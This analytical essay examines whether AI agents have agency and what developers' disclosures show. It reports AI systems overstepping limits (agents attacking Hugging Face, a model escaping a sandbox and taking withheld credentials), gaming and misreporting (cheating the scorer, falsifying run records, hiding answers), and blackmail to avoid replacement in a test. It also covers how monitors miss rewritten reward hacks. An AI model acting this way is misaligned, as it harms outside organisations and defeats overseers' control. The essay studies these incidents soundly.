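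The two tests also presented different temptations. Training can teach a model to respect the kinds of boundary its developer thought to test without teaching it to respect all others. A model may also recognise that it is in a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its results. Recognising this could make the model more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because nothing is real. AISI's simulation has the same problem, and the Hugging Face attack does not prove that the agents would have acted the same way in ordinary use. The disagreement over Astra is a good reason to name the conditions when describing a model's propensity.

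### Switched-off safeguards

The testers had turned off the cyber classifiers for the Hugging Face tests and for both of AISI's exercises, so nothing blocked the agents' actions. OpenAI reports that its usual filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as high-risk, and that a separate review system would have caught most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. An ordinary customer would therefore have been much less likely to see an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But these filters act on a model's requests and outputs, so turning them off does not explain why the model tried to attack an outside company.

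Other safeguards do change what a model tries to do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that customers use. This is the clearest demonstration of the difference between capability and propensity, because the model's underlying skill stayed the same. It also supports the objection, because it suggests that the bare test set-up greatly increased the misbehaviour. The finding is preliminary, though, and OpenAI was testing its own product. Even after a hundredfold reduction, there could still be many incidents if enough people use the model. If 10% of runs had gone wrong before, for example, one in a thousand still would.

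Some evidence comes from outside hacking tests. OpenAI ran a simulation based on 54,218 tasks from its internal use of Codex. According to Socket, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra bypassed an application's access controls to create users directly in a database. In another, it obtained a credential and used it to read private messages. Misbehaviour still occurred in this simulation, though at far lower rates than in the hacking tests, as the objection would predict.

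AISI has seen no clear sign of agents behaving outside testing as its own did in July. But developers cannot simply avoid the test conditions, because they switch off filters to measure what a new model can do. OpenAI also acknowledges that its research systems often run without the safeguards its customers get. The strongest models will therefore probably run at times under the conditions that produced these incidents before anyone outside the company can use them.

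## Does acting without being asked amount to agency?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, and some writers think this is enough to show agency. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, defines agency as "the initiative to act" in One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*. He treats the break-in as the most important evidence that AI systems no longer always wait to be given work. By his definition, an unrequested action shows agency, and the only open question is how often such actions happen.

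Other writers say a real agent must also have goals of its own. By that definition, the agents might not qualify even if they attacked Hugging Face unasked, because they could still have been serving OpenAI's goal throughout.

### The capacity to refuse

Enrique Fernández-Macías, a sociologist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the strongest case for this view in "The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work", an essay in Social Europe. The essay builds on his earlier paper, *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026), which divides human work into an operational part, made up of steps that someone can specify, and an agentic part, which includes interpreting situations and using judgement. He argues that machines can take over only the operational part. AI seems to do the agentic part too, but he calls its agency "simulated rather than real", because a system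 with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can.

The essay defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals". Its test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. Fernández-Macías argues that OpenAI's agents failed this test because they stayed focused on passing even though many of their tasks were impossible. He writes that real agents would have questioned and probably refused such tasks, and would have broken out of their test environment to be free.

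Fernández-Macías expects the objection that people also carry out absurd orders without ceasing to be agents. He answers that agency depends on whether someone can refuse, even if they don't. An accountant who falsifies a report for his manager has to overcome his own judgement or discomfort, which is why we hold him responsible. Fernández-Macías argues that the AI agents had nothing to overcome, because they had no goals of their own that an assigned goal could conflict with.

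This answer makes the incident much weaker evidence for his view. If agency depends on whether the agents could have refused, the fact that they carried on does not show that they lacked it, just as a regiment's obedience does not show that its soldiers are unable to desert. He needs another reason to think the agents had nothing to overcome. The essay's reason is that they had no ends of their own, but the incident was supposed to show that.

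Some of the agents' records do seem to show conflict. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then joined because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. If a person had written this, we would probably say she had overcome a scruple. Fernández-Macías could reasonably reply that OpenAI had supplied both the goal and the limits on how to pursue it, so the agent was only choosing between two instructions. The motives METR reports, such as learning how the scorer worked, also came from the tests, so the incident gives little reason to think the agents had an independent aim.

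Fernández-Macías's claim that real agents would have tried to get free is harder to defend. Not everyone with their own goals puts freedom first. A chess player who cares only about winning a tournament will stay at the board even if the door is open. A system whose only goal was a high score might have behaved as these agents did. Fernández-Macías would still deny that the goal was the system's own, because OpenAI had given it the task.

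But people also get many of their goals from others. A woman may care about medicine because her parents raised her to, and we would still say she has goals of her own. If a goal had to be free of all outside influence, few human goals would qualify. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests a more useful standard, which is that a highly autonomous system can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it.

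It is unclear whether the July agents met this standard. OpenAI had trained agents to share work through an official tool, but it had not meant to train them to help one another cheat. Helping one another cheat could count as a new goal or as an old one applied in the wrong place.

### The agents that declined

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack, and at least one called it malicious. Fernández-Macías discounts these cases because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which he takes as a sign of statistical variation rather than a principled position.

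Reasons can affect what a language model writes even though chance does too. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so two runs with the same starting text can end differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents refuse to deceive someone in 40% of runs when he appears to be real and in 5% when he appears to be part of a simulation, with everything else unchanged. Chance would decide which runs ended in refusal, but the apparent presence of a real victim would make refusal eight times as likely.

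Consistency would not show that a system had principles either. A spam filter blocks the same message every time, but nobody thinks it does so on principle, and a person with sincere principles may sometimes act against them. To find out whether an agent's refusals respond to reasons, testers would have to change one reason at a time and count the refusals. The July records don't allow a clean comparison because each agent had its own history of work and messages.

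A better reason to doubt that these refusals show agency in the essay's sense is that the agents that stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face were following their instructions. OpenAI had assigned hacking tests, not the attack. The agent that objected to emailing a dataset's owner said that doing so would manipulate a real person. It raised this objection on a board where agents were already working far outside their tasks, so obedience to the task does not explain it well, but training in how to treat people might.

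Language models commonly refuse requests, and GPT-6 Astra refused most requests for forbidden help with hacking in OpenAI's tests. Fernández-Macías would presumably not count these refusals as evidence of agency, because OpenAI had trained the model to make them. But then his test depends on whether the values behind a refusal are the system's own, which observers cannot tell from the refusal alone.

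He also discounts agents that "sacrificed" their own runs to get information for the others. He attributes this behavior to training in coordination, and the word "sacrificed" to the humanlike language these systems use. METR's report gives another reason for caution. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen an improperly obtained answer, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. Some of the agents that took risky experiments on themselves were already "poisoned", so they may have believed they had little to lose.

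The essay therefore has an explanation for every kind of behaviour in the incident. It attributes the actions of agents that carried on to obedience, and the refusals of others to statistical variation. Even a real attempt to get free might not settle the matter, since someone could say the model was imitating science fiction.

It would help if people who think these systems only ever serve assigned goals said beforehand what would change their minds. One candidate is a system that gives up some of its score on many unrelated tasks to pursue the same unassigned goal, and finds another way when someone blocks the first. If its developers had not trained it to pursue that goal, the view would be hard to defend. The July incident is not evidence of this kind, because it involved one benchmark over a few days.

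### Plans as stories

Newport denies that language models have intentions, because of how they produce text. In *AI Reality Check* (2026), a podcast episode released three months before the attack, he says that a model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats. When someone asks for a plan, the model continues the request as if it were the beginning of a story, writing what a plan would typically look like. Nothing checks the steps against a goal or a set of rules, he says, and the model doesn't change from one word to the next.

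Newport applies this to a well-known test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model received fictional emails indicating that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer on multiple occasions. Newport thinks the emails so obviously set up a story about a rogue AI that the model simply completed it.

His account is a good reason not to take a model's words at face value. When one of OpenAI's agents found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Human writing is full of such exclamations, so a model could produce one without any excitement.

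The claim that nothing checks the plan is less convincing for an agentic system, whose next output depends on the result of each step. Newport allows that coding agents work fairly well because ordinary software can test the code and report any failure. Hacking tests provide similar feedback. The July agents also held back answers they knew to be correct because they expected the scorer to reject them. They were comparing an action with a rule, even if they were wrong about the rule. One could still call this a story about a hacker who checks his plans, but the story would have to include the checks, and the system would act on them.

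A system may have intentions even if its parts have none. People have intentions, though a description of their brain cells firing wouldn't mention them. Newport is right that the model's internal settings stay the same throughout a run, but the growing text preserves the results of earlier steps and can change what the system does next.

### What living agents have

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives a more detailed argument that does not depend on refusals. It draws on theories that explain the mind through the body and its activity, and concludes that a language model fails to meet three conditions for autonomous agency.

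The first condition is individuality. A bacterium keeps itself in existence by feeding and repairing itself, but a language model is not the product of its own activity, and a conversation leaves it unchanged. The second is normativity, which requires a system to generate its own norms or goals. Running out of food is bad for a bacterium because it will die, whereas a model's standards of success come from outside. The third is interactional asymmetry, meaning that the agent starts and sustains its dealings with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros say language models only partially fail this condition. They describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

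Putting the model in a loop matters most for the third condition. A person still starts the run, but the system may then keep itself going for days. Training complicates the first condition, because what a model does in training affects what it becomes. Fernández-Macías notes that OpenAI wiped the agents' communication channels between two phases of the incident, and that the agents rebuilt them because training had reinforced the behaviour. But OpenAI's scoring shaped the model, and the model did nothing like feeding or repairing itself.

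Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions identify a real difference between AI systems and living things. The conditions are less useful for predicting what a system will do, since a program that does not maintain itself can still break into a company. Barandiaran and Almendros also warn against playing down AI systems so much that people overlook their real capacities. They criticise the idea that most of the risk would disappear if people stopped believing the hype.

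### Humanlike language

Some critics object to describing these systems in human terms. After METR and OpenAI published their reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of "agent civilizations" that grew desperate, conspired and died. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied in a post, much of which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). Seth writes that the agents do not experience, assume, think or want anything. He argues that humanlike language distracts from OpenAI's poor containment, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

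The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes a similar case in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. She borrows the critic Steven Poole's term "unspeak" for words that slip an argument into a description. Calling the agents a civilization, for example, invites readers to imagine a society with motives before anyone has shown that one exists. She points out that a scientist could describe a virus just as dramatically, but readers are less likely to think a virus has a mind because it doesn't use language.

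Seth claims both that the agents have no feelings and that they do not assume or want anything. Nothing in the incident shows that they have feelings, and the attack can be explained without them. The second claim is much harder to defend, because the agents' mistake about the scorer is central to what happened. Even Fernández-Macías, who denies that they have agency, writes that a "mistaken assumption" led them to attack. Olson writes that they "deceived their human overseers".

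Seth compares the agents to water, which "finds its way down a slope". The comparison works for a system that always takes the step with the best immediate result. Water in a hollow does not climb out to reach a lower valley, but the agents did something like this when they spent days on experiments that gained them nothing directly and were aimed at passing later.

In an addendum that Olson quotes, Patel defended himself by saying "I don't see the value in refusing to use the language of intention" when people can't easily understand the behaviour without it. This is a good defence of "assumed" and "searched for", which help explain what the agents did next, but not of "death", which adds nothing. "Sacrifice" can even make the explanation worse if the agent thought the scorer would reject it anyway.

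### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea into a theory of the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dung uses this idea to define the simplest kind of goal. A system has such a goal if saying so helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program qualifies, because someone who assumes that it is trying to capture the queen can often guess its next move. We learn nothing more about a pocket calculator by saying that it wants correct answers, so it does not qualify.

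Dung adds that such goals are real patterns in behaviour and do not exist only in an observer's mind. The July agents show such a pattern. Someone who knew they were trying to learn about the scorer would have expected them to look for records of other tests, and to try another route if OpenAI closed the first. Someone who knew only that they ran in a loop and produced text would not have expected either.

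This standard is easy to meet, and it does not distinguish a goal that a system originated from one that a person assigned. Many definitions of AI agents don't make this distinction either. The standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, quotes a definition of an agent as something that can understand high-level objectives, list the actions they require and carry them out, with or without supervision. That definition includes the phrase "assigned intention". Fernández-Macías treats assigned goals as a reason to deny agency, but under this definition they are part of how an agent normally works.

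### Agency by degrees

Graded accounts of agency avoid choosing between a definition that admits thermostats and one that may exclude every machine. Chai and Railton begin with very simple cases, such as a sponge larva that swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but only the larva uses its senses and internal resources to get there. They count the larva as a very limited agent, like a robotic vacuum cleaner.

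People mostly set the goals of current AI systems, but Chai and Railton do not think that agency in general requires goals from outside. Humans and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans, which helps them adapt to new circumstances. Chai and Railton can therefore accept much of what Fernández-Macías says about AI systems' goals and still reject his conclusion that the systems are not agents.

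They also list more advanced capacities, including joint planning and regulating one's behaviour in light of norms. The July agents were much better at the first than the second. They planned together and, METR found, developed conventions for coordinating their work, such as signals to hold or stop. Yet most of those active on the board joined an attack that they often recognised as out of scope. If they had been better at regulating themselves by OpenAI's rules, they would have had more agency in this respect and been less dangerous.

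Dung's account of agency has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He defines each closely enough to apply it to a particular system. He classifies ChatGPT or language models in general on some of them, and the other scores below are inferences from his criteria.

| Dimension | What it covers | Chat model | OpenAI's July agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Steering towards certain outcomes in varied situations | Minimal | High |
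| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and learning beyond what its designer built in | Absent at the first level | Partial |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person's help | Absent | Considerable, through computers |
| Planning | Taking steps that pay off only later | Minimal | High |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons it can reflect on | Unclear | Unclear, with more evidence for it |

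**Goal-directedness.** Dung thinks the best way to predict a complex language model is to credit it with the goal of predicting text accurately, which gives a chat model a minimal score. To score high, a system must choose actions by the value of their expected outcomes and not by habit. Submitting a correct answer normally earns a reward in training, so habit would have led the July agents to submit the answers they had calculated. The agents withheld those answers because of what they expected the scorer to do. This suggests a high score, although behaviour is only indirect evidence of how the model made the choice.

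Dung uses "autonomy" to mean more than working without direction at each step. His first level is the ability to start acting without being prompted, which he says ChatGPT lacks. The second requires enough learning to develop new behaviour and goals. OpenAI started every July agent, so it is doubtful that they reach the first level. There is a stronger case for the second, since they adopted aims that OpenAI had not intended, such as falsifying the records of their runs. However, their internal settings stayed fixed, so anything they learned during a run was in their text and files.

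A chat model has no efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. Dung gives a program in a video game a low score because it affects only a virtual world. The July agents deserve a higher score because they ran code on another company's servers, but Dung reserves the highest scores for systems that act directly on the physical world.

**Planning.** Dung accepts an argument that reinforcement learning gives a system at least a minimal ability to plan, because the system learns to take steps that bring a larger reward later. Chat models get a minimal score because developers train them partly in this way. The July agents planned much more than this. According to METR, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents also warned newcomers not to look at the calculated answers, so that the scorer would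 have no reason to disqualify them later.

Dung counts a system as having intentionality if it has beliefs and can examine its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He assumes that the system does not need to be conscious, though he admits that this is controversial. The agent that dropped its plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent objected may have done something like examining and revising its reasons. But a model's written reasoning might not match what produced its behaviour, so the intentionality score remains unclear for both systems.

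The same language model could appear in both columns of the table. A bacterium would score higher than the chat model on autonomy and efficacy but lower on planning, which is a good reason not to rank all three systems in a single order. A critic such as Fernández-Macías could accept the table's scores for efficacy and planning and still argue that the agents had too little of the kind of autonomy that produces new final goals.

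Graded accounts also have a practical use. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues that developers and regulators need ways to measure and control how much agency a system has. It criticizes tests of AI agents for usually measuring agency together with intelligence, for example by counting completed tasks. It also discusses "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that would explain the world without acting in it. Such a system would be very intelligent but score low on several of Dung's dimensions.

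### Who answers for what an agent does?

Many people who deny that AI systems have agency are worried about who gets the blame. Fernández-Macías argues that responsibility always lies with whoever sets a system's goals and the conditions under which it works. If people think the system is an agent, they may hold it responsible instead of the company.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that official investigators looking into OpenAI risk building the company's defence for it if they start by asking why the model misbehaved. They list the company's decisions over 64 days. On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and did not shut the runs down. In late June, after a security alert, staff advised that an evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI learned that someone had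 gained administrator-level control of the agents' shared server, made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and reject the idea that agency is a property of an individual system. They argue that it depends on social relationships, including who is watching and who has to account for what happens. They also point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models have agency, since this can shift blame from the company to an opaque machine.

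These are good reasons to distrust a company that talks about rogue agents. But we can hold developers responsible without denying that their systems have agency. In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even though the employee has her own goals, can refuse orders and is also responsible for the harm. Similarly, a dog owner may have to pay if the dog bites a neighbour without being told to.

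Hacker and Holweg (2026) accept that AI agents are becoming more autonomous and conclude that people need stronger ways to hold humans accountable for them. Their proposals include a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to risk and a legal list of acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent.

Denying agency can also help a company avoid blame. If a model is only an instrument, its developer can say that the customer who gave the instruction is responsible. This problem did not arise in July because OpenAI trained the agents, set their goals and ran the tests. In ordinary use, a customer sets the goal and the developer shapes how the system pursues it. Fernández-Macías assigns responsibility to both kinds of decision, but a court could not decide how to divide that responsibility just from knowing that the system has no goals of its own.

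Investigators therefore have reason to study the model's behaviour as well as the company's decisions. If OpenAI knew that its agents tended to break restrictions when they got stuck, it would have a harder time claiming that the attack was a surprise. Evidence that the agents acted without being asked would then strengthen the case against OpenAI, whether or not anyone calls this behaviour agency.

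Fernández-Macías, the most thorough defender of the claim that these systems are not agents, does not think their lack of agency makes them less dangerous. He compares the July agents to the paperclip maximiser, which in his view also has no agency and is "an extremely dangerous instrument which humans are incapable of handling safely". He thinks that AI systems are becoming harder to contain, and that it is getting harder to make sure they understand goals as people intend. He calls for urgent measures to govern and control them.

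## What does it show if a developer describes no autonomous action?

Most evidence about how an AI system behaves starts out inside the company that built it. Anthropic can read the records of what Mythos Preview did on its computers, while outsiders mostly know what the company has published. Step 3 of the argument is that the developer's published material describes no autonomous action by the model. This is false for Mythos Preview, but someone who had read only the announcement could easily believe it.

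### Four documents about one model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the announcement, the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, a system card of more than 240 pages and a separate risk report.

| Document | Direction by a user | Work without human help | Unrequested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Anthropic's staff used the model to look for flaws | It found nearly all the flaws without human steering | None in Anthropic's own text |
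| Technical post | It finds and exploits flaws when a user directs it to | Nobody helped after the first request | None in the accounts of particular flaws |
| System card | Separates what a user asked for from what the model added | Staff gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less often | A few dozen significant incidents in internal use |
| Risk report | Leaves out deliberate misuse by people | Anthropic uses it more autonomously than any earlier model | Willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks |

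The announcement mainly covers a security partnership and the danger of people misusing the model. In one sentence, Anthropic refers readers to the system card for the model's "safety properties".

The technical post is more exact about what people did. Carlini and colleagues write that the model exploited the FreeBSD flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no person took part after the initial request. That request asked, among other things, for exploits, so that staff could decide which flaws to report first.

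Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes different behaviour. Besides the posts about its escape from a sandbox, it lists several things that earlier versions did inside the company. One version was preparing code for an employee and published it on a public website, which the employee did not want. Another was asked to stop a single evaluation and also stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Several times, the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

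In rare cases, an early version also seemed to hide what it had done. In one case, it came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it had been told not to use. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that the answer must not look too accurate. Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved versions that Anthropic later retrained. The company says the final version is greatly improved but not completely free of these tendencies.

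Anthropic's risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), concludes in its summary that the overall risk from the model's own misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Someone who read only the announcement would learn that the model can find flaws without human steering, but not that it had done things nobody asked for. News coverage did not reliably report this either. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, created its entry for the unrequested posts on 30 July, almost four months after Anthropic had described them. Its editors note that the coverage was mostly about the model's security skills. Anyone who opened the system card could still find the incidents. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses them as its main evidence that unauthorised actions can arise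 while a model pursues a goal its user assigned.

Step 3 is false if "autonomous action" means autonomy, as the announcement shows, or unrequested action, as the system card shows. If the term means a model pursuing goals of its own, Anthropic describes no such case. The company says that after substantial investigation it is fairly confident the incidents were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, with no unrelated hidden goal behind them. This explicit denial is more useful than silence because outsiders can question the reasons given for it.

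### Silence as evidence

If another developer's documents really do describe no unrequested action, how much this shows depends on how likely they would be to mention one if it had happened. Parents learn very little from a head teacher's Christmas letter that doesn't mention bullying, because such letters hardly ever mention it. They learn much more if an inspector interviews 200 pupils in private and reports finding no bullying.

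Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this exact. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are 200 AI systems, and 100 of them sometimes take unrequested actions while the other 100 never do. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these systems should give it a 50% chance of sometimes taking unrequested actions.

Now suppose that developers' documents are silent about 60 of the 100 systems that take unrequested actions, because nobody noticed or nobody wrote it down. They are silent about 95 of the 100 that don't. (The other five developers report something ambiguous that was really within the request.) The reader learns that the documents about one system are silent. There are 155 such systems, and 60 of them take unrequested actions, so the probability is 60/155, or about 39%. In symbols:

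```
P(acts | silence) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39
```

The developer's silence lowered the probability that the system takes unrequested actions only from 50% to 39%. If the developers had tested specifically for such actions and reported everything they found, silence about a system that takes them would be much rarer. If developers were silent about 10 such systems instead of 60, the probability after silence would fall to 10/105, or about 9.5%.

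The conclusion also depends on how likely autonomous action seemed beforehand. After the break-in at Hugging Face, someone assessing a similar system in similar conditions might reasonably start with a probability well above 50%.

| Starting probability | After silence in an ordinary document | After silence following targeted tests and full reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 49% |

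These percentages aren't estimates for any actual system, since real documents don't come with a figure like 0.6 attached. The calculation is useful because it shows that the number to argue about is the chance of silence if the model had misbehaved. The Mythos Preview announcement was unlikely to mention misbehavior even if it had happened, because the announcement was about something else. We know this because the model had misbehaved and the announcement did not mention it. Its silence should therefore have barely changed a reader's opinion of whether the model had misbehaved.

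### Why a developer may have nothing to report

A developer can only describe what it has noticed. If it notices unrequested actions in half of the systems that take them, and describes them in 80% of those cases, it will describe them for 40% of such systems and be silent about the other 60%. Even if it honestly described every case it noticed, it would still be silent about 50%.

A developer may miss autonomous actions because it does too few runs. In AISI's July tests, 10 of 122 runs (about 8.2%) contained an unsanctioned action. If a tester made ten independent runs of a system with that rate, the chance of seeing no such action would be about 43% (0.918¹⁰). The tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. AISI's runs were not independent, since some agents followed instructions that earlier ones had left. This makes a small sample even less reliable, because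 incidents can come in clusters and a tester can easily sample only the runs between them.

Rarer behaviour takes far more runs to find. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 61% chance of containing no attempts. Anthropic noticed the attempts because it used software to review several hundred thousand episodes.

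Some external users also tried early versions of the model on a small scale and reported no serious incidents of this kind. Inside Anthropic, where far more people were using the model for long and difficult jobs, there were a few dozen. The external users were sincere, but their lack of reports was a poor guide to how the model behaved.

#### The 24-hour review

Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a behaviour, matters as much as the number of runs. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic limited the first usable version to a small group for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of test. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers, used another model to probe for bad behaviour, and pressed Mythos Preview to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which it refused to do. The review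 found that the model sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not. It found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in ordinary work. Anthropic gives three reasons for missing it. The model playing the user could not convincingly fake very long sessions, and the worst behaviour was rare even in those. Only a few people had access, which limited the variety of tasks. Testers also had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures. If Anthropic had published a report that evening, it would have omitted all of the worst incidents, and everyone who worked on it could have believed it was complete.

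The tasks also have to give the model a reason to get round its restrictions. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that the model most often tried to do this when it lacked access it needed for its task, or when a fault stopped it from working normally. A test made up of solvable tasks with all the right permissions would seldom create these conditions. The model may also suspect that it is in a test. Anthropic estimated from Mythos Preview's internal activity that it considered this possibility without saying so in about 29% of the transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests.

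#### Other versions and other scaffolds

A report that describes no autonomous action is weak evidence about later versions of the model, because it covers one version and training may continue after the tests. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised Mythos Preview for exceeding its permissions or taking destructive shortcuts, and later versions behaved better in settings the new tasks had not copied. More training could also make a model behave worse, as it did when OpenAI's agents earned rewards for probing their surroundings.

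Customers also put models into scaffolds that the developer never tried, and small differences in the surrounding text can have large effects. In one outside test, the context already contained steps where the model appeared to have undermined its own safeguards. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue in the same way, although it generally did better on tests without such a history. A scaffold that passes notes from one run to the next could supply a similar history by accident. A scaffold can also make a model safer, as OpenAI found when its customer version cut attacks on outside systems by up to a hundredfold. Testing only the bare model can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

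#### What the monitor misses

Developers have more runs than people can read, so they rely on software to flag problems. Anthropic tested an important part of its training monitor on examples of reward hacking, and it flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some transcripts to make the cheating less obvious. None got past the monitor after one rewrite. After up to ten rounds in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train the model against this monitor. The 90% figure is more useful for ordinary cheating, as long as the cheating resembles the examples.

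A model with goals of its own might avoid doing anything suspicious because it expects to be caught. Anthropic accepts that a lack of bad behaviour in such a model "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". It considers such a model very unlikely among those up to Opus 4.6, because it would expect a less careful failure to have revealed the problem first. It gives that argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which improved on its predecessor by more than earlier models had.

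A well-behaved model and a cautious deceiver would behave alike, so a good record can't rule out deception. Other kinds of evidence can help, such as tests of whether the model can keep a secret at all. When an investigator program tried to extract a password from Mythos Preview over long conversations, the model could not reliably keep it secret. Unless the model was deliberately doing badly, which Anthropic thinks unlikely, it probably could not have sustained a long and careful deception in April 2026.

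### How long disclosure takes

The public may not hear of an unrequested action for months, even when the developer has noticed it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, and this became public in September.

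These delays do not prove concealment. A developer may discover a breach long after it happened, and then has to find out what the model did and warn the victims. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. Security researchers also have good reasons to delay publication. Carlini and colleagues allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a software maker and publishing the details, so the maker has time to fix it.

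A delay in disclosure can mislead readers, whatever its cause. Someone who checked Anthropic's publications in early July would have found no disclosure of the April breaches and might have taken this as a sign that there had been none. If incidents commonly take three months to become public, a lack of reports about the last three months is almost no evidence that nothing happened, and a model released six weeks ago has hardly any public record.

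Developers' assessments change as incidents are disclosed. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 summed up the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. The September card for Mythos 5.1 referred to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in security tests.

Documents can also change after people have read them. In the introduction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic originally said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it limited this claim to the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview, and promised only a path to "significant improvement". Someone who quoted the first version in May would have overstated the confidence Anthropic was then claiming. The public report also omits passages that Anthropic thought would help people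 misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets.

### When developers claim too much

Developers may also exaggerate, since a model that sounds too powerful to release attracts customers and investors. If a risk assessor believed every such claim, defenders could spend money on the wrong threat, and governments could write rules for abilities that no system has. These mistakes would be as serious as those made by assuming that a model did nothing autonomously whenever its developer describes no autonomous action.

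The most quoted claim about Mythos Preview is that it found thousands of serious flaws. Over 99% of its findings were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote, so they could not publish details. They acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. For many of the flaws they published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. When the document is published, anyone can recalculate the string and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April and has not changed it since, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

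The larger numbers are estimates based on 198 of the model's reports, which contractors reviewed by hand. The contractors' severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if the remaining reports are similar, the model had found over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

A sample of 198 is large enough for this purpose if it is representative, in which case the true rate of exact agreement is probably between about 85% and 93%. The bigger problem is that Anthropic first sorted the findings and sent the most severe to human contractors for review, so the 198 may not resemble the thousands that nobody had checked. Anthropic was also paying the contractors.

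Bruce Schneier has a different objection, that Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the model produced. In a hypothetical case, a model reports 1,000 flaws, a filter discards 800 as mistakes, and experts agree with nearly all of the remaining 200. The high agreement rate is accurate, but it describes the model and the filter together. Anthropic used this kind of filter by having a second copy of the model check each report before any person saw it.

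The discarded reports don't affect a claim about how many real flaws are in the final list, but they matter a great deal to a volunteer who maintains a small project and receives unfiltered reports. The type of flaw also matters. Carlini and colleagues had not yet found a false alarm among the memory errors the model reported in FFmpeg. Schneier's doubt applies more strongly to logic errors, which are harder to confirm.

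Outside results since April partly support both sides. The survey by Lbath and colleagues reported a high confirmation rate in a much larger sample than the original 198, which is good reason to believe most of the flaws were real. But in curl, most of the model's reports were false alarms. By June, Anthropic itself was saying that the bottleneck in security had become verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws such models find. When the number of reported findings grows faster than people can verify them, it should be treated as less certain.

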